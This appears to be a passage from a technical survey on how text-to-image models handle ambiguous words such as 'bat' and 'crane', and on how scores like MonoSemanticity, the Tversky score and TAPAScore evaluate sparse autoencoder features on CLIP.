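A mixed encoding need not produce a mixed picture, and *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) measured how often it does. Linguists helped choose 171 homonyms whose senses are easy to draw and to tell apart. Each word was the entire prompt for 11 open models, with 50 random seeds per model (a seed fixes the noise that the image starts from), which gave 94,050 images. Crowd workers marked every listed sense they could see. Each image went to at least three workers, and up to nine if they disagreed. An image counts as a duplication if the agreed answer includes two or more senses.

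| Model | No listed sense | One sense | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogView 4 | 25.3% | 71.8% | 2.9% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 28.5% | 68.1% | 3.4% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 10.6% | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.4% | 87.6% | 5.0% |
| PixArt Alpha | 29.7% | 64.8% | 5.5% |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 9.9% | 84.1% | 6.0% |
| Playground 2.5 | 9.1% | 83.9% | 7.0% |

The other four models fall between CogView 4 and Playground 2.5. Some of the rates are low partly because they include images that show none of the listed senses. Without those images, the range becomes 3.9–7.8%, and PixArt Alpha moves from fourth place to first, just ahead of Playground. The workers did not agree on about 9% of all the images. Many of those probably only hint at a second sense, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

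Individual words varied widely around the averages. "Heel" produced two or more senses in 60% of images and "diamond" in 57%, but "crane" did so in only 2.5% and "space", PS-Eval's standard example, in 0.2%. For "bat", 87% of the images showed the animal, 38.5% showed Batman and none showed a baseball bat. The first two figures add up to about 126%, so at least a quarter of the images must have been counted as showing both the animal and Batman.

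The mixture that White and Cotterell found is compatible with this if one sense usually dominates the encoding. Context can then strengthen the weaker sense enough for both to appear, which would explain why the prompts of Rassin and colleagues worked so much better than bare words. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by measuring the weights and the images together. An SAE test that uses only the bare word "bat" would get images of animals and superheroes but no clubs to compare them with.

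### Where the sense goes wrong

When a generator draws the wrong sense, either the text encoder or the denoiser could be responsible. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, separated the two by changing the vectors that pass between them. If the encoder turns a prompt into vectors $h_1, \ldots, h_N$, one per token, the denoiser receives

$$\tilde{t}_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if token } i \text{ belongs to the chosen word} \\ p_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

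where $p_i$ is the vector for padding, the filler that takes up unused space in a prompt. The resulting image shows what the denoiser makes of that word's vectors alone.

When the encoder processes the whole prompt "bats fly around a baseball stadium", the vectors for "bats" produce an image of baseball bats, but when it processes only "bats fly", they produce animals. The denoiser is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how the encoder used the rest of the sentence.

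Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts of this kind, partly from Rassin and colleagues. They kept a prompt only if human annotators found the intended sense fully unambiguous and the model still drew a different one. In 93% of cases, the ambiguous word's vectors from the full prompt already gave the wrong sense, while its vectors from the shorter phrase gave the right one. The main experiments used FLUX.1 schnell, which relies mostly on the T5 encoder. In T5, unlike in CLIP, a token's vector can reflect words both before and after it.

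They then put the clean vectors back into the full prompt. This reduced the share of prompts with the wrong sense from 94% to 14% in FLUX.1 schnell and from 79% to 20% in FLUX.1 dev. A method that instead restricts each object to its own part of the image reduced it to 43% in schnell and 39% in dev. The starting rates are high because of how the team selected the prompts, but the large drop is still good evidence that the encoder causes most of these errors.

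A further experiment uses prompts that really are ambiguous, such as "a crane in the field". The user chooses the bird or the machine, and the method replaces the vector for "crane" with one that encodes the chosen sense. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) judged that the picture matched the choice in 95% of cases. The paper says only that the test covered "several ambiguous words" with two interpretations each, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The experiment does show that the denoiser can usually draw either sense when the surrounding words stay the same. It does not show whether the original vector held a mixture of the two senses, because the method discards that vector.

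The encoder doesn't cause every bad image. Kaplan and colleagues also took the encoder's vectors for objects that were missing from the image and fed them into T5's own decoder to generate descriptions, which were correct in 67% of cases. In those cases, the encoder had apparently represented the object, but the denoiser had failed to draw it.

Google's closed model Nano-Banana, a more capable generator, also confuses word senses, but less often. Kaplan and colleagues gave it the same 110 prompts, each with a matched version such as "bats flying above a football stadium". They counted an error when the matched prompt produced the intended sense and the original did not. This happened in 26% of cases, and in 42% when the ambiguous word came after the misleading cue. They attribute these errors to the encoder too. The effect of word order fits that view, but they couldn't check it directly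 because they had access only to the images.

### Labelled senses from Visual Word Sense Disambiguation

A test covering many words needs phrases with labelled senses and a way to recognise those senses in a picture. Visual Word Sense Disambiguation supplies both. Raganato, Calixto and colleagues, two of whom created Word-in-Context, set it up as a shared competition in *SemEval-2023 Task 1* (2023). A system receives an ambiguous word with one or two words of context and must pick the matching image out of ten. One competing team's paper, *UAlberta at SemEval-2023 Task 1* (2023), gives "baseball bat" as an example.

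At least one of the nine wrong images shows another sense of the word. Others show different things from the same domain, such as a zebra when the target is a crane. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. CLIP, comparing its embedding of the phrase with those of the images, was right on 60.5% of the English test items, and the best competitor reached 84.0%. *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting* (Bhattacharya, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) raised CLIP's hit rate from 58.1% to 62.2% by averaging its embeddings over several rewordings, such as "a photo of bank erosion", and over altered copies of each image. Some of the remaining errors will be confusions with images from the same domain, so the hit rate doesn't directly measure how well CLIP separates senses. Even so, CLIP evidently sometimes misses the intended sense of a phrase that is clear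 to a person.

A prompt test could use the phrase as part of the prompt and the correct image as a reference for the sense. Annotators had to choose context words that settle the target's meaning without giving away the image on their own. This makes it harder for a system to succeed from the topic alone than it is with PS-Eval's sentences.

The dataset would need considerable work first:

- In English, annotators checked only the 463 test items and 16 trial items. The 12,869 training items come from an automatic procedure that also includes unambiguous words and takes its context from the word's general category, as in "chef cook".
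- Raganato and colleagues did not build the items as pairs. PS-Eval needs the same word in two senses, and also in one sense twice, so someone would have to find or write the missing partners.
- *UAlberta at SemEval-2023 Task 1* points out that the candidate images are not restricted to a fixed list of senses, so some distinctions may be much finer than others.

Kaskov and colleagues' word list would help with the last problem, because the linguists excluded senses that overlap or are hard to draw. They left out "orange", for instance, because the fruit is itself orange. Their list has no context phrases, so the two resources complement each other. Neither is designed for verbs, but *Bridging Lexical Ambiguity and Vision* (2026), a review of the field, describes an older task that covers verb senses.

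### Making a fair pair of prompts

If the top SAE feature in the denoiser changes between "a bat hanging in a cave" and "a bat lying on a baseball field", the change may reflect the two senses of "bat" or, equally, the rock and grass. No one seems to have published prompts that separate these explanations for an SAE. The comparisons proposed below draw on the controls in the experiments above but have not been tested.

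| What changes | First prompt | Second prompt | Other reasons for a new top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | a fruit bat on a stone floor | a baseball bat on a stone floor | The objects look different, and so do the words "fruit" and "baseball" |
| Scene | a fruit bat on a stone floor | a fruit bat in a green field | Background, lighting, pose |
| Wording | a fruit bat on a stone floor | a small winged mammal on a stone floor | The model may draw another animal |
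| Seed | a fruit bat on a stone floor | the same prompt | Chance differences between images |

A clear prompt does not guarantee the right picture. Kaskov and colleagues tested this with Russian words that each have only one meaning but become ambiguous in English. After a plain translation, 50% of the images showed the wrong sense. About half is expected if a word has two senses and every image shows one of them, because each image is then right for one intended meaning and wrong for the other. A more useful result is that the error rate fell only to 22% when a language model expanded the Russian prompt before translation. At that rate, if errors were independent, the images for both senses of a word would be right only $0.78^2 \approx 61\%$ of the time.

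More context can also increase the mixing of senses. In another experiment, Kaskov and colleagues asked a language model to expand each bare English word into the best image prompt containing it, without asking it to choose a sense. With PixArt Alpha, 80% of the images from the expanded prompts for "spring" showed two or more senses, presumably because flowers and a stream of water go well together. A context for "bat" should therefore rule out the unintended sense, which "flying over a baseball stadium" does not do. Kaplan and colleagues consider the animal the obvious reading of that phrase, whereas Rassin and colleagues use a flying bat as an example of real ambiguity.

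Someone then has to check the images, probably with a model if the set is large. The model's reliability depends on the question. When Kaplan and colleagues used a vision-language model to check whether a given object was present, it matched human judgement in 93% of the sampled cases. In the harder task of Kaskov and colleagues, where a second sense may be only a visual association, another such model matched human answers on about 92% of images. Always answering "no" would have matched more often, because about 95% of the images had no duplication. The correlation with human answers was at most 0.37. It is safer to ask separately whether the image contains an animal and whether it contains a club, and to have people check a sample.

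Dropping images with the wrong sense introduces its own bias, because the remaining pairs are the ones the generator handles well. The score therefore doesn't measure how the generator treats ambiguous prompts in general. Reporting how many images fail the check would at least show the size of the problem.

Backgrounds usually differ more between images of different senses than between images of the same sense, because baseball bats tend to appear in stadiums and the animals in caves. An SAE with no features for either kind of bat could therefore score above chance. Placing both objects on the same stone floor removes most of this advantage. The same-sense pairs need some variety too, because an SAE could get near-copies right just by detecting that almost nothing had changed.

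A more basic problem remains even after matching the scene. A fruit bat and a baseball bat look nothing alike, so an SAE on the denoiser could have different top features for them even if English had a separate word for each. Success would then show that the SAE separates two kinds of object, whether or not they share a name.

The unambiguous wording serves as a control. For example, the top feature might separate the two objects in 90% of pairs when the prompts use "a small winged mammal" and "a wooden stick for hitting baseballs", but in only 60% when they use "fruit bat" and "baseball bat". The 30-point drop would then be associated with the ambiguous word. If both wordings gave 90%, the word would have made no measurable difference. A lower figure for the descriptions than for the ambiguous wording would suggest that the descriptions are poor prompts.

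"Bat" is an awkward word for this control because it has no good everyday synonym in either sense. "Club" is itself polysemous, and "flying fox", the name of a kind of large bat, may well produce a fox. Descriptions can also bring back the sense they were meant to exclude. Rassin and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site" and got both a bird and a construction crane, though the prompt didn't include the word "crane". This did not happen with "a bird and a construction site". The control images therefore need the same check as the others.

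Each prompt needs images from many seeds, because the top feature may change from one seed to the next. If it changes in 40% of pairs that differ only in their seed, a change in 45% of different-sense pairs is little evidence that the feature depends on the sense. Using the same set of seeds for every prompt also helps, since images that start from the same noise tend to have similar layouts. The number of seeds limits the precision of the results. Rassin and colleagues report 11 out of 12 for the bat, which is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 98%. A result of 46 out of 50 would narrow that range to about 81% to 97%.

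### Testing the text encoder

An SAE on the text encoder can be tested without images, which makes the test much closer to PS-Eval. The SAE in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder and treats every token as a separate example. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) also works token by token, inside the encoder's layers. *Concept Steerers* points out that many generators share a few text encoders, so one SAE can serve several of them. Test results for that SAE would also apply to each of those generators.

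CLIP's text encoder processes prompts from left to right, so the activation at "bat" is identical in "a bat flying out of a cave" and "a bat leaning against a locker", and any SAE must give the same top feature for both. "A fruit bat" and "a baseball bat" avoid this problem because the context comes before "bat".

Even then, the word's own token may be the wrong place to look. Kaplan and colleagues repeated their single-token experiment on SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP. For 55% of the words and expressions they tested, no single token produced a recognisable image of the thing named, compared with 11% in FLUX. The marker at the end of the prompt produced an image matching the whole prompt in 62% of cases, compared with 73% for the full set of tokens. Part of the 55% may be a side effect of the method, which replaces the informative end marker with an empty one. A careful test would examine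 both the word and the end marker. At the end marker, the activation also represents the stone floor and everything else in the prompt, so the scene needs to match there as well.

The ideal result is also less obvious for a bare "bat" than for a word with context. If White and Cotterell are right that the encoding is a mixture, a good SAE should activate two features, one for the animal and one for the club. A top-feature rule would select only the stronger one. Activating both would correctly describe the mixed input and would not indicate that either feature is polysemantic.

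### Testing the denoiser

The SAEs of Surkov and colleagues are on the denoiser, so a test of them should start from text vectors whose sense is already known. Otherwise an error in the text encoder looks like a failure of the SAE. With the replacement method of Kaplan and colleagues, one could keep the prompt "a bat on a stone floor" and replace the vector for "bat" with the one from either "a fruit bat" or "a baseball bat". The scene description and the starting noise would be the same in both cases. In a CLIP-based generator, the later tokens and the end marker also carry information about the bat, so their vectors would have to come from a prompt with the same sense.

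The method also helps to locate a failure:

1. If the inserted vectors produce the wrong object on their own, the encoder has probably not supplied the sense.
2. If they produce the right object on their own but the full prompt does not, the problem arises when the denoiser combines them with the rest of the prompt.
3. If the full image is right but the top feature fails to change, the SAE becomes a suspect. The feature could still be a perfectly good one for something that both images share, such as an object lying on a floor.

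For CLIP-based generators the first step is less reliable, given how often single tokens produced nothing recognisable.

White and Cotterell's sums suggest a test in which ambiguity itself reaches the denoiser. Let the inserted vector be

$$v(\lambda) = \lambda\, v_{\text{animal}} + (1-\lambda)\, v_{\text{club}},$$

and raise $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 in small steps. At the ends, the generator should draw one object. In between it may draw the other, both, or some hybrid. If the SAE has separate features for the two objects, the club feature should weaken as the club disappears from the image, and the animal feature should strengthen as the animal appears. A feature that stays equally active throughout would need a closer look, using unrelated images to find out whether it mixes the two objects or represents something they have in common. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with an SAE.

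## Sparse autoencoders on CLIP and the scores given to their features

Testing CLIP with ambiguous images requires first knowing what an SAE's features respond to in ordinary images. A feature that fires on the duck-rabbit could represent ducks, ink drawings, or a mix of ducks and something unrelated. Researchers have proposed several scores to check this, but they give conflicting results even on whether a larger dictionary is better.

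Most SAEs on CLIP have served other purposes. Lim and colleagues used PatchSAE, which works on individual image patches, to study what happens to CLIP's visual concepts when the model is adapted to a new task. Stevens and colleagues edit features to test hypotheses about what drives a vision model's predictions. ConceptScope looks for biases in image collections, and SPARC learns features that stand for the same concept in images and in text. Joseph and colleagues measured how precisely changes to a feature alter CLIP's output, and found that only a small minority of features steer it reliably. A feature with a second, weaker meaning is acceptable for many of these uses but not for a test with ambiguous images, because the image might activate the feature through that second meaning.

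### Scoring a feature by the images that activate it

The MonoSemanticity score comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, by Mateusz Pach and colleagues. It measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. A second vision model, by default DINOv2, judges the similarity. Let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity between DINOv2's embeddings of images $n$ and $m$, and let $\tilde a_n$ be the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that its lowest value in the collection is 0 and its highest is 1. The score is

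$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

This is an average over all pairs of images, in which a pair counts for more if the feature fires strongly on both. Suppose a feature has activation 1 on one parrot, 0.5 on a second parrot, 0.5 on a ruler and 0 on everything else. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.8 and each has a similarity of 0.1 with the ruler, the score is

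$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25} = 0.38.$$

Without the ruler it would be 0.8.

Unlike Gupta and Kumar's Polysemanticity Index, this score does not test for separate clusters, so a feature that mixes two unrelated things can score as high as one for a single, loosely defined concept. The average CLIP similarity that Surkov and colleagues used has the same weakness.

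An earlier preprint of the paper prints a different formula, which divides by $N(N-1)$, the number of ordered pairs, instead of by the total weight. That can't be how Pach and colleagues computed their results. In a collection of 50,000 images, a feature that fired at full strength on 50 identical pictures would score

$$\frac{50 \times 49}{50{,}000 \times 49{,}999} \approx 0.000001,$$

yet both versions of the paper report the same scores, many of them above 0.9. The published version corrects the formula.

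Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, use the corrected formula too, and found a much faster way to compute it. If $h_n$ is the embedding of image $n$, scaled to length 1, then

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\|w\|^2 - v}{u^2 - v}, \qquad u = \sum_n \tilde a_n, \quad v = \sum_n \tilde a_n^2, \quad w = \sum_n \tilde a_n h_n.$$

Squaring a sum multiplies every pair of its terms, and subtracting $v$ removes each image's pairing with itself. For 65,536 images, this cut the computing time from 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

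### SAE features against CLIP's own neurons

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on ImageNet, using the activation of CLIP's class token, an extra position that summarises the whole image. The table in the main text gives only the score of the best neuron or feature in each layer, which says little about a typical one. The appendix of the preprint also has the averages and the worst scores. These are the figures for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer, which has 768 dimensions:

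| | CLIP's neurons | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 | ×16 | ×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Worst | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.12 |

The average feature scores far lower than the best one. The average score rises up to an expansion factor of 4 and then falls, and it is lower at 64 than at 1.

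The scores of CLIP's own neurons are suspiciously uniform, averaging 0.0135 in every layer with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. This is probably because an ordinary neuron, unlike an SAE feature, has some activation on almost every image. After rescaling, most of these activations may be near 0.5, which would give all pairs of images similar weights. The score would then be close to the average similarity of two random images, whatever the neuron responds to.

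Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.5 for every image except those of parrots, which make up 1% of the images and raise it to 1. Pairs of parrot images then carry only $(0.01/0.505)^2 \approx 0.04\%$ of the total weight. Even if parrot images had a similarity of 0.9 to each other, the neuron would score 0.0139 instead of 0.0135. If its activation were 0 for all other images, it would score 0.9 with the same parrot similarity.

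So a score of 0.01 is not evidence that a neuron is polysemantic. CLIP's neurons may well be polysemantic, and the paper shows one whose strongest images are clearly mixed. The same problem with the scores weakens the finding that about 90% of features beat the neurons, even in an SAE with no more features than CLIP has dimensions. A fairer comparison would set all but each neuron's highest activations to zero before scoring it. Comparisons between SAEs don't have this problem, at least when the SAEs are about equally sparse. In those comparisons, stricter sparsity gave higher scores but worse reconstruction. An SAE with one active feature per image explained 31% of the variance, compared with 67% for one with the usual 20.

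### Do people agree with the score?

Pach and colleagues recruited 71 workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. Each question showed two grids, each with the 16 images that most activated a neuron or feature, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". There were 1,000 questions with three answers each. The majority picked the grid with the higher score 82.8% of the time. (The preprint says 79.0%, but the table in its own appendix fits the higher figure.)

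People agreed with the scores much more often when the gap between the two scores was large. When the gap was less than 0.1, they agreed in 56.6% of cases, which is not much better than guessing. When it was more than 0.8, they always agreed. The team chose the pairs so that the gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The standard deviation of the scores is below 0.2, so two features picked at random from one of these SAEs would usually have closer scores, and agreement on random pairs would probably be lower.

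The workers judged only how alike the top images looked, which leaves two gaps in the validation. First, images can look different and still share a concept, as a striped tiger and a striped sofa do, so a monosemantic feature can get a low score. Second, broad concepts generally score lower than narrow ones. A feature for birds is as monosemantic as one for owls, but its images vary more. Pach and colleagues also trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things with their biological classification. The three features in the first group, which has to reconstruct the activation on its own, averaged 0.06. Features in the last group, which tended to fit narrower branches of the classification, averaged 0.24.

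A feature's top images can also fail to show a second meaning. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show a CLIP feature that activates most strongly on images of polar bears and ice, but also activates more weakly on images of sports and food. The MonoSemanticity score counts weak activations, though with less weight, so their method, MonoLoss, trains the SAE with an added penalty of one minus the average score in each batch of images. For one SAE on CLIP, this raised the score from 0.36 to 0.51 and lowered the explained variance only from 78.6% to 78.1%.

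These SAEs were trained to score highly, so the increase in their scores is not independent evidence of cleaner features. Class purity, the share of a feature's images that belong to their most common class, is better evidence. It rose in every combination of model and SAE tested, in one case from 0.152 to 0.723.

### Steering LLaVA with CLIP features

LLaVA is a language model that receives images through CLIP. Pach and colleagues set one SAE feature to a fixed value at every image patch and passed the decoded result to the language model. In one test, they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem. As they raised the value of a pencil feature, the poem became more about pencils.

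They then tested 100 features, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They compared the results with those of difference-in-means steering, which adds the difference between the model's average activations with and without a concept.

| | SAE feature | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| It appears and the answer still follows the prompt | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppressed concept disappears | 64.4% | 64.0% |
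| It disappears and unrelated images keep a correct description | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The SAE is no better at changing the target concept, but it disturbs other things less, as one would expect from a cleaner direction. Even so, insertion failed more often than it worked.

In a further test, LLaVA had to describe an image in one word. Steering raised the CLIP similarity between that word and the feature's top images from 0.212 to 0.259 when the image was blank. Random pairs of images and class names score 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so steering closed about half of that range. (The paper's figure of 22% is relative to the starting value of 0.212.)

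These results are weak evidence about whether the high-scoring features are monosemantic. The SAE used for steering was trained on individual patches, while the scores above are for SAEs on the class token. Steering can also have effects broader than the feature. For example, a feature for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog. Pach and colleagues think this may be a limitation of the language model rather than the SAE.

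### The effect of CLIP's crowded embedding space

The MonoSemanticity score depends on which model is used to measure the similarity between images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between images was 0.07 in DINOv3 (a successor to DINOv2), 0.33 in BLIP2 (another model of images and text) and 0.52 in CLIP. CLIP's embeddings are crowded into one part of the space, so even unrelated images have fairly similar embeddings. A feature that fires at random will therefore score about 0.52 when CLIP is used to measure similarity. In the paper's experiments, CLIP consistently gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest, whichever model the SAE came from.

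This problem doesn't affect the main results of Pach and colleagues, because they measured similarity with DINOv2, where the average is close to zero. When they used a version of CLIP instead, the score of the raw neurons rose from 0.01 to 0.48.

Most of the inflation seems to be a constant offset, which is easy to remove. If $c$ is the average similarity of two random images, then

$$\frac{\text{MS} - c}{1 - c}$$

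is 0 for a random feature and still 1 for a perfect one. The score of the raw neurons can stand in for $c$. For the Matryoshka SAE with an expansion factor of 4, the average score is 0.23 with DINOv2 and 0.62 with CLIP. After this correction, which is not part of either paper, the two averages are 0.22 and 0.27. In the user study, CLIP's scores also agreed with people about as often as DINOv2's did. The crowding therefore matters a lot when comparing scores from different judges, and much less when ranking features with the same judge.

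Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no judge. They count a feature as active on an image if it exceeds its average activation in the training data, which gives each image $n$ a set $B_n$ of active features. The similarity of two images is then

$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cap B_m| + \alpha\,|B_n \setminus B_m| + \beta\,|B_m \setminus B_n|},$$

an index that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1977. The numerator counts the features that the images share, and the other two terms count those that only one of them has. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, the setting in the paper, this is simply the shared features divided by all the features active on either image. If one picture activates wings, beak, feathers and sky, and another activates wings, beak, feathers and branch, the similarity is 3/5. The Tversky score of a feature is the average similarity over up to 1,000 pairs of images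 that activate it.

The idea is that a feature for wings will usually fire alongside beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic feature fires in many different settings. In one example that supports this, a DINOv3 feature for a mix of animals, textures, boats and food had a Tversky score of 0.05, while one for islands and musical instruments had 0.12. The MonoSemanticity score gave both about 0.3 and ranked them in the opposite order.

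Over whole SAEs, the two scores usually agree for SAEs on DINOv3, with correlations mostly above 0.75. For SAEs on CLIP, with CLIP as the judge, the correlations range from 0.22 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński describe the agreement for CLIP as moderate to strong in all cases, but a correlation of 0.22 is weak.

To see which score is more useful, they trained a linear classifier on the features of each SAE to recognise 100 kinds of object. They then removed the features with the largest weights for one kind and measured how much the accuracy for it fell. If the features are monosemantic, removing a few should be enough. Across the 18 SAEs for each model, the correlations between the average score and the drop in accuracy were:

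| Features removed | CLIP, Tversky | CLIP, MonoSemanticity | DINOv3, Tversky | DINOv3, MonoSemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The Tversky score does better for CLIP, and Filus and Pokuciński attribute this to the crowding. But a plain offset can't be the reason, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. The difference may be partly noise, since with only 18 SAEs a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.27 to 0.86. Sparsity could also explain all these correlations. Removing one feature takes away a larger share of the information in an SAE with 10 active features per image than in one with 64, whether or not any of the features are monosemantic.

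The Tversky score is also circular, because it is calculated from the same SAE features it evaluates. If an SAE contained many near-copies of the same polysemantic feature, they would all fire together and raise each other's scores. Filus and Pokuciński acknowledge this possibility and suggest also checking how much the underlying embeddings vary among a feature's images. Broad concepts are again at a disadvantage because a feature for the colour red, for example, will fire alongside many different features.

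### Comparing features with human labels

Neither score shows what a feature means. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) starts from concepts that people have already labelled in two image collections. CUB has photographs of birds with 312 labelled attributes, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and COCO has everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object.

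A feature matches an attribute if it is active on the images that have the attribute and inactive on the others. Klotz and colleagues measure this with $F_1$, the same combination of precision and recall as in PS-Eval. But feature splitting can spread an attribute over several features, so they also match groups of features, with a method that they call Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit:

1. Choose the feature that best matches the attribute's images.
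2. Remove the images on which it fires from the target.
3. Choose the feature that best matches the remaining images, and count the group as active whenever any member is active.
4. Stop after three features, or earlier if the group's $F_1$ no longer improves.

Suppose 100 images show a striped breast. One feature fires on 50 of them and on nothing else, so it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an $F_1$ of 0.67. A second feature fires on 40 of the other 50 and on 10 unrelated images. Together, the two features have a precision, recall and $F_1$ of 0.9. The recommended version chooses each feature using $F_{0.5}$, a variant that gives precision more weight than recall, because the other features in the group can make up for low recall.

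The matching score is the average $F_1$ over all attributes. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good match by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

#### Pairs of images that differ in one attribute

A feature can match a concept well by responding to the context in which it usually appears. A feature for beaches, for example, could match "surfboard" well without responding to surfboards at all. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used FLUX.2, an image generator and editor, to make pairs of images that differ in one respect. In synCUB, a bird's breast might change from solid to spotted while its pose and background stay the same. In synCOCO, one kind of object disappears from a scene. After checking, 2,933 pairs remained in synCUB and 2,534 in synCOCO. People checked every synCOCO pair, but for synCUB they reviewed only the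 pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. In a blind check, they rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged synCUB pairs, so roughly one in ten unflagged pairs is probably faulty.

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures how the matched groups respond. Let $g_{\text{add}}$ be 1 if any feature matched to the added attribute is active and 0 otherwise, and define $g_{\text{rem}}$ in the same way for the removed attribute. Then

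$$\text{TAPAScore} = \overline{g_{\text{add}}(\text{after}) - g_{\text{add}}(\text{before})} \;-\; \overline{g_{\text{rem}}(\text{after}) - g_{\text{rem}}(\text{before})},$$

where the bars are averages over all pairs. If the group for "spotted" always switches on and the group for "solid" always switches off, the score is $1 - (-1) = 2$. SynCOCO only removes objects, so its maximum is 1 and the two datasets' scores are not comparable. Features that are always active score 0, as do features that follow only the background.

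This is the closest of the tests of SAEs on CLIP to the sentence pairs in PS-Eval, and it is stricter in one way. Two sentences that use "space" in different senses usually differ in topic as well, whereas a synCUB pair is meant to keep everything else fixed. The activity threshold is cruder, though, because a feature that falls from 5 to 0.1 still counts as active, so the score does not change. Klotz and colleagues defend ignoring activation strength by arguing that a feature whose strength distinguishes several concepts is not properly disentangled.

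#### Checks with untrained SAEs

A useful score should be highest for a trained SAE, lower for one with random weights, and lowest for random activations. The matching score and TAPAScore both follow this order, and TAPAScore is almost zero in both random cases. The MonoSemanticity score, averaged over all features, differs little across the three.

Klotz and colleagues note that the MonoSemanticity score was not designed to rate a whole SAE. The image collections may also partly explain the result, at least for CUB, which contains only birds, so even a random selection looks fairly uniform. But the result casts further doubt on the comparison with CLIP's raw neurons. An untrained SAE also leaves most features at zero for any given image, so it avoids the problem of the resting value. If it scores nearly as well as a trained one, part of the gap between features and neurons comes from sparsity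 rather than from anything the SAE has learned. Pach and colleagues did not include an untrained SAE as a baseline.

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether an edit affects features for attributes it should not change. On average, the feature groups for these attributes switched on or off in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. They consider these rates low, but the synCUB rate seems rather high. Faulty edits may account for some of it.

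A linear classifier trained on the embeddings with the human labels, a baseline that PS-Eval lacks, matched the attributes much better than any SAE did. The embeddings therefore contain more information about the attributes than the matched features capture, so the shortfall comes from the SAEs, not CLIP.

Some apparent failures come from the labels. For "orange upperparts", the matched features found birds with orange undersides. The features captured the colour but not its location, a sensible concept that the list of attributes doesn't include. For "purple underparts", none of the four strongest images was right, probably because such birds are too rare in the training data.

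### Why wider dictionaries look better on one score and worse on another

Pach and colleagues found that the best feature's score rises with dictionary size and reaches a perfect 1.00 at an expansion factor of 64. Klotz and colleagues found that larger dictionaries often lower TAPAScore, and they recommend moderate sizes. These findings are compatible, and there are at least three reasons for the difference.

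The simplest explanation is that a larger dictionary has more chances of producing an extreme score. If each feature has a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above 0.95, the probability that at least one does is about 7% with 768 features and 99% with 49,152, even though the typical feature is no better.

Rare features make extreme scores more likely still. If a feature fires on just two images, its score is the similarity of those two, so a pair of near-identical photographs is enough for 1.00. The worst scores confirm that wide SAEs contain very rare features. In the fast formula above, $\|w\|^2$ can't be negative, so a feature that is equally active on $n$ images can't score below $-1/(n-1)$. The lowest score in the widest SAE is −0.12, which requires $n$ to be 9 or less. (If the activations are unequal, this is an effective number, and the feature may also fire weakly on other images.)

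Feature splitting has opposite effects on the two kinds of score. When a general feature breaks up into specific ones, each covers a narrower range of images, which raises its MonoSemanticity score. The human labels don't get narrower at the same time. Suppose the feature for "striped breast" splits into $m$ equally common features, one for each kind of bird. A group of three then has perfect precision but a recall of only $3/m$, which gives

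$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 3/m}{1 + 3/m} = \frac{6}{m+3}.$$

The match is perfect with three features but falls to 0.4 with 12. Removing the stripes would switch off the group in only a quarter of the pairs. Each of the 12 features might still be monosemantic.

On COCO, the matching score rose with the size of the dictionary up to 512 or 1,024 features and then levelled off, while TAPAScore fell for three of the four types of SAE at the largest sizes. Splitting can't explain this, and the problem is more likely to be context. For "sports ball", the best match in an SAE with 2,048 features was a feature whose four strongest images were all related to tennis, and one of them showed no ball. Such a feature matches the labels well because tennis scenes usually contain balls, but it stays active when an editor removes the ball, since the court and the player remain. A larger dictionary is more likely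 to contain a feature that fits the labels through context in this way. The MonoSemanticity score would probably be high as well, since tennis scenes look alike.

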